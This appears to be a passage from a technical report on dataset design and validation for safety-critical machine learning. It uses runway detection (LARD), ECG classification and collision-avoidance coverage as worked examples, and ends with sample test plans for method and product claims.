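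The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the study can't show how common these views are. Still, it suggests that better file-sharing software won't be enough. Sandhaus and colleagues propose simulated versions of crash-prone scenes, universities as intermediaries, and laws that specify which data companies must share. Tambon and colleagues recommend partnerships between universities and individual companies. Such a partnership can give one research team realistic data quickly, but other teams can't check the results if the data stay private.

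### The case for shared benchmarks

Koch notes that perhaps five graduate students can judge a specialised paper by reading its code, whereas a benchmark score lets many more people see what it contributes. Shared benchmarks also help people with few resources enter the field, because a student with one computer can try an idea on MNIST. They also let outsiders check claims. Carlini and Wagner could test ten published defences, and Recht and colleagues could rebuild two famous test sets, because the originals were public.

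If every team chose its own data, the advantages of shared datasets would disappear. Research on attacks against tabular models already has this problem, as 53 studies use 61 datasets. A sensible compromise is to test on one or two established datasets as well as on those that suit the claim. The established datasets allow comparison with earlier papers and, because they are small, require little extra compute.

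### Datasets built for a real task

The National Academies found that few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, and that they cover very few applications. They recommend new ones for ordinary prediction, for reinforcement learning, for models of a system's users, and for detecting unfamiliar inputs or departures from the operational domain. Each dataset should divide its task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers would then try to keep the risk below a limit for a whole range of possible mixes of scenarios. For one mix, the risk is

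R = Σₛ P(s) · e(s) · h(s)

where P(s) is the probability of scenario s, e(s) is the error rate in it and h(s) is the harm from an error. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2 per cent of people in car parks, where the harm is 1 unit, and 0.5 per cent on fast roads, where it is 50 units. If the share of encounters on fast roads rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the overall miss rate falls from 1.85 to 1.4 per cent, but the risk rises from 0.043 to 0.112. A dataset without scenarios and severities would make the second situation look safer.

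LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset built for a real aviation task. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) found no public images of runways seen from the front of a landing aircraft. The company Daedalean had worked on the problem with aviation authorities but had not disclosed its networks or training data.

Ducoffe and colleagues generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio. Once a person has marked the four corners of a runway, software can calculate where those corners appear in any number of these images, so labelling takes very little work. The training set has 14,433 images from 16 airports, and the synthetic part of the test set has 2,221 images from 40 airports that are not in the training set. The researchers labelled only 103 real images, taken from videos of landings, because they had to mark each one by hand.

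They also stated the operating conditions as numbers. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point and within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline, with similar limits on its height and orientation. The weather is clear, it is daytime, and the whole runway is visible.

If a dataset's conditions are stated as numerical limits, others can check whether the data meet them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images, about 64 per cent, met the stated conditions. Nobody could have checked this if the conditions had been given only as "landing approaches in good weather". Some of the other images may fall outside the limits because Ducoffe and colleagues generated positions by adding Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to the middle of each range.

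Some operating conditions are hard to translate into properties of images. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, use LARD to show how a developer might translate them. A requirement to work in mist, for instance, becomes a range of contrast and brightness, whose distribution may differ between Toulouse and Montreal. They also limited the operating conditions to one runway, because a detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. This made the task clearer but much less useful, since airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

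*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) added such airports. It has about 110,000 images from 260 airports, with half of the airports reserved for testing. Other researchers had already used the first version to study robustness, uncertainty and explanations, so the dataset has given several parts of the field a common aviation task.

### Synthetic images and real cameras

The images in LARD 2.0 come from five programs, including virtual globes and flight simulators. Each program takes roughly 15 to 40 hours to generate its share on ordinary hardware. Bougacha and colleagues tested whether using varied sources matters by training the same detector on eleven sets of images: five from a single program each, five from all but one program, and one from all five.

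Training on the full mixture gave the best average score. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on test images from other sources. A developer who relies on synthetic data should therefore use several generators.

All the test images came from the same five programs, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between synthetic images and reality. The 103 real images in the first version can give only a rough estimate of it. Even if a detector found the runway in every one, and the images were independent, this would support only the claim that it misses about 3 per cent of runways or fewer. The real images also differ systematically from the synthetic ones. For example, in the real images the runway tends to be towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.

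Until someone properly measures the gap between real and synthetic images, EASA's preference for real test data seems sensible, and synthetic images are most useful for training and for finding faults in conditions that are rare or dangerous to record.

### Leaving out one source at a time

When data come from several hospitals, developers often pool them and split the pool at random into training and test sets. Patients from every hospital then appear in both sets, which hides the drop in accuracy that usually occurs at a new hospital. The alternative is to train on all hospitals but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each has been left out.

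In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared the two procedures on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the US and Europe. They set aside each source in turn, used both procedures on the other four to predict a model's score, and then measured the model's actual score on the source they had set aside. The score is AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the diagnoses.

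| Model | Average error of prediction, random split | Average error, leaving out a source | Typical size of error, random split | Typical size, leaving out a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splits overestimated performance for all four models. Leaving out a source almost removed this bias for three of them and slightly underestimated the transformer's performance. Some underestimation is expected, because each test model is trained on one source fewer than the final model. Individual predictions still varied a lot, so the typical error for the two neural networks fell only a little. These averages are rough because there were only five sources.

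The procedure needs one training run per source, which is usually feasible. Making the sources compatible can take more work. One hospital used a different system of diagnostic codes, so Leinonen and colleagues matched the codes with the help of two cardiologists and had to estimate one missing label with a statistical model.

### Choosing datasets by how much they differ

Nine similar datasets can provide less evidence than two independent ones, so a researcher should measure how different the datasets are before choosing among them. One way is to train a classifier to tell which dataset an example comes from. In the heart study, always naming the largest source would be right about 42 per cent of the time, so a much higher accuracy would mean that the sources differ. But a classifier can succeed by using a trivial difference, such as the Google watermark that could separate LARD's original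 synthetic images from real ones.

If the conditions of each example are known, a developer can compare their distributions instead. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the share of condition x expected in operation and Q(x) is its share in the test data. Suppose 10 per cent of flights take place in fog but only 2 per cent of the test data do. Then D is about 0.08, which is "good" on the paper's proposed scale even though the test data contain only a fifth of the fog they should. If the test data contain no fog, D is about 1.06, far above the failing mark of 0.5. The method gives empty categories a probability of one in a million to avoid dividing by zero. The scale's thresholds are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits.

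*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure of the difference between two datasets: the share of combinations of conditions in one that are missing from the other. If one dataset contains 100 combinations and the other lacks 40 of them, the difference is 0.4. Camera position should be one of the conditions, because *Towards Safer Cities* warns that models trained on data from passenger cars may transfer poorly to other viewpoints.

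Testing on datasets that differ greatly helps support a claim about a method, while a claim about a product needs test data that differs little from the conditions of use. Measuring these differences takes little effort, but there is less evidence that it works than there is for holding out whole data sources for testing. A large measured difference may also have little effect on a model's errors.

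### Counting combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a dataset contains. Suppose a car is meant to work in three kinds of weather (clear, rain and fog) and three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), on two kinds of road (motorways and city streets). Its test set contains five kinds of scene: clear days on a motorway, clear days in a city, rainy days in a city, clear dusk in a city and clear nights on a motorway.

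| Conditions | Possible pairs | Pairs in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 9 | 4 |
| Weather and road | 6 | 3 |
| Light and road | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 11 |

The test set covers 52 per cent of the pairs. Adding five more kinds of scene would cover the rest: rain at dusk on a motorway, rain at night in a city, fog by day on a motorway, fog at dusk in a city, and fog at night on either type of road. The test set would then cover every pair but only ten of the 18 full combinations.

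*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of software failures, but this may not hold for neural networks. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that many studies of coverage in deep learning have used MNIST. The evidence for combinatorial testing of neural networks is therefore rather narrow.

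Large datasets can have very low coverage. Stefani and colleagues examined 1.97 million records from simulations of VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided the conditions into 192,000 combinations, and the records covered 6,455 of them, or 3.36 per cent.

They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. For example, if the other aircraft flies level and 10 seconds remain, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap of about 533 feet. A gap of 100 feet counts as a near collision, so the developer can ignore gaps above 633 feet. Removing all such combinations left 76,416, of which the records covered only 2,001. More than two-thirds of the combinations in the original records did not need testing.

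The method's main benefit is that it gives developers a list of missing scenarios to simulate. However, Stefani and colleagues had already reduced the problem from more than 55 million combinations, partly by assuming that the other aircraft keeps a fixed vertical rate, which a real safety case would have to justify. They also stress that a combination counts as covered once it has one record, even if the system gives the wrong advice in that record.

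A developer with a limited budget can instead select the most dangerous cases. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) found more missed pedestrians by choosing higher-risk images, such as those with small or partly hidden people. Neither approach gives an unbiased error rate. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) points out that test sets chosen to cover combinations don't represent normal use.

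### A fixed panel of architectures and a stated scope

To broaden their evidence about models, researchers could agree on a small panel of architectures and test each new method on all of them. The panel might include ResNet-50, a modern CNN and a vision transformer, with a tree ensemble for tabular data. In verification, GDVB can already generate networks that vary in a controlled way.

A panel of three roughly triples the computation needed for training. The heart study suggests this can be worthwhile, because any of its four models would have shown that random splits are too optimistic, but the size of the error ranged from 0.040 to 0.112 across the four. Researchers might eventually tune their methods to the panel, so they should replace one member every few years and keep the others for comparison.

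Stating the scope of a claim takes almost no effort. Koch suggests that authors explain why their dataset suits the task. They should also name the architectures, disturbances and conditions they left out. Ducoffe and colleagues did something similar when they separated the task of finding new runways in synthetic images from that of finding familiar runways in real ones. A model's failure on the second task can't be due to an unfamiliar runway.

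The scope should also specify which cases count as errors. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways within the stated conditions and another on those plus runways slightly outside them. The second detector scored lower (0.63, compared with 0.70 for the first), mainly because correctly finding a runway just outside the limits counted as a false alarm. When they stopped penalising such detections, the first scored 0.69 and the second 0.70.

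### A plan for a method claim

Suppose a team wants to claim that its training method reduces image classifiers' errors in fog and blur. Before running experiments, it limits the claim to photographs from ordinary cameras and decides to accept a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy on clear images.

The team chooses nine datasets from different makers, with different subjects, cameras and numbers of classes. It includes CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier papers and GTSRB because it shows road signs. At least two of the nine should contain real fog, since the method might help only with simulated fog. The team trains three architectures on each dataset, with and without the method, using three random seeds. That makes 9 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 training runs, or 54 if the team has enough compute for only one seed.

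For each dataset, the team averages the improvement over architectures and seeds, so the 81 pairs of training runs give nine results for the sign test. The method has to improve results on at least eight of the nine datasets. The team also publishes the results for each architecture and for the worst dataset. If the method helps CNNs but not transformers, the team should claim only that it works for CNNs and test that claim on new data.

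### A plan for a product claim

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its runway detector fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches. The claim covers one type of aircraft, in clear daylight, at 40 named airports, and within stated limits of distance and angle.

During development, the manufacturer uses several image generators and fills in missing pairs of conditions, such as low sun with snow beside the runway. It also leaves out a few airports at a time to check whether the detector depends on familiar surroundings. These tests help find faults but don't provide the final failure rate.

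To validate the system, the manufacturer records real landing approaches that it has not used in development. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends validating a system with the equipment it will use in operation, and with each condition as common in the data as it is expected to be in operation. Airlines could make the recordings on ordinary flights, with pilots landing the aircraft as usual. The manufacturer counts each approach as one sample because its frames are similar.

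About 3,000 independent approaches without a failure would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With one failure, about 4,750 approaches would be needed. If the 3,000 approaches are spread evenly over 40 airports, each airport has only 75, and 75 approaches without a failure support a rate of at most about 4 per cent at that airport. The claim is therefore about the average over the 40 airports, and a regulator may want more data from any that look unusual.

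A pilot has time to react to a failure 3 miles out but may not have time just before touchdown, so the manufacturer should set a stricter limit for the last part of the approach and test that part separately. The manufacturer also has to repeat the final test if it retrains the detector or moves the camera.
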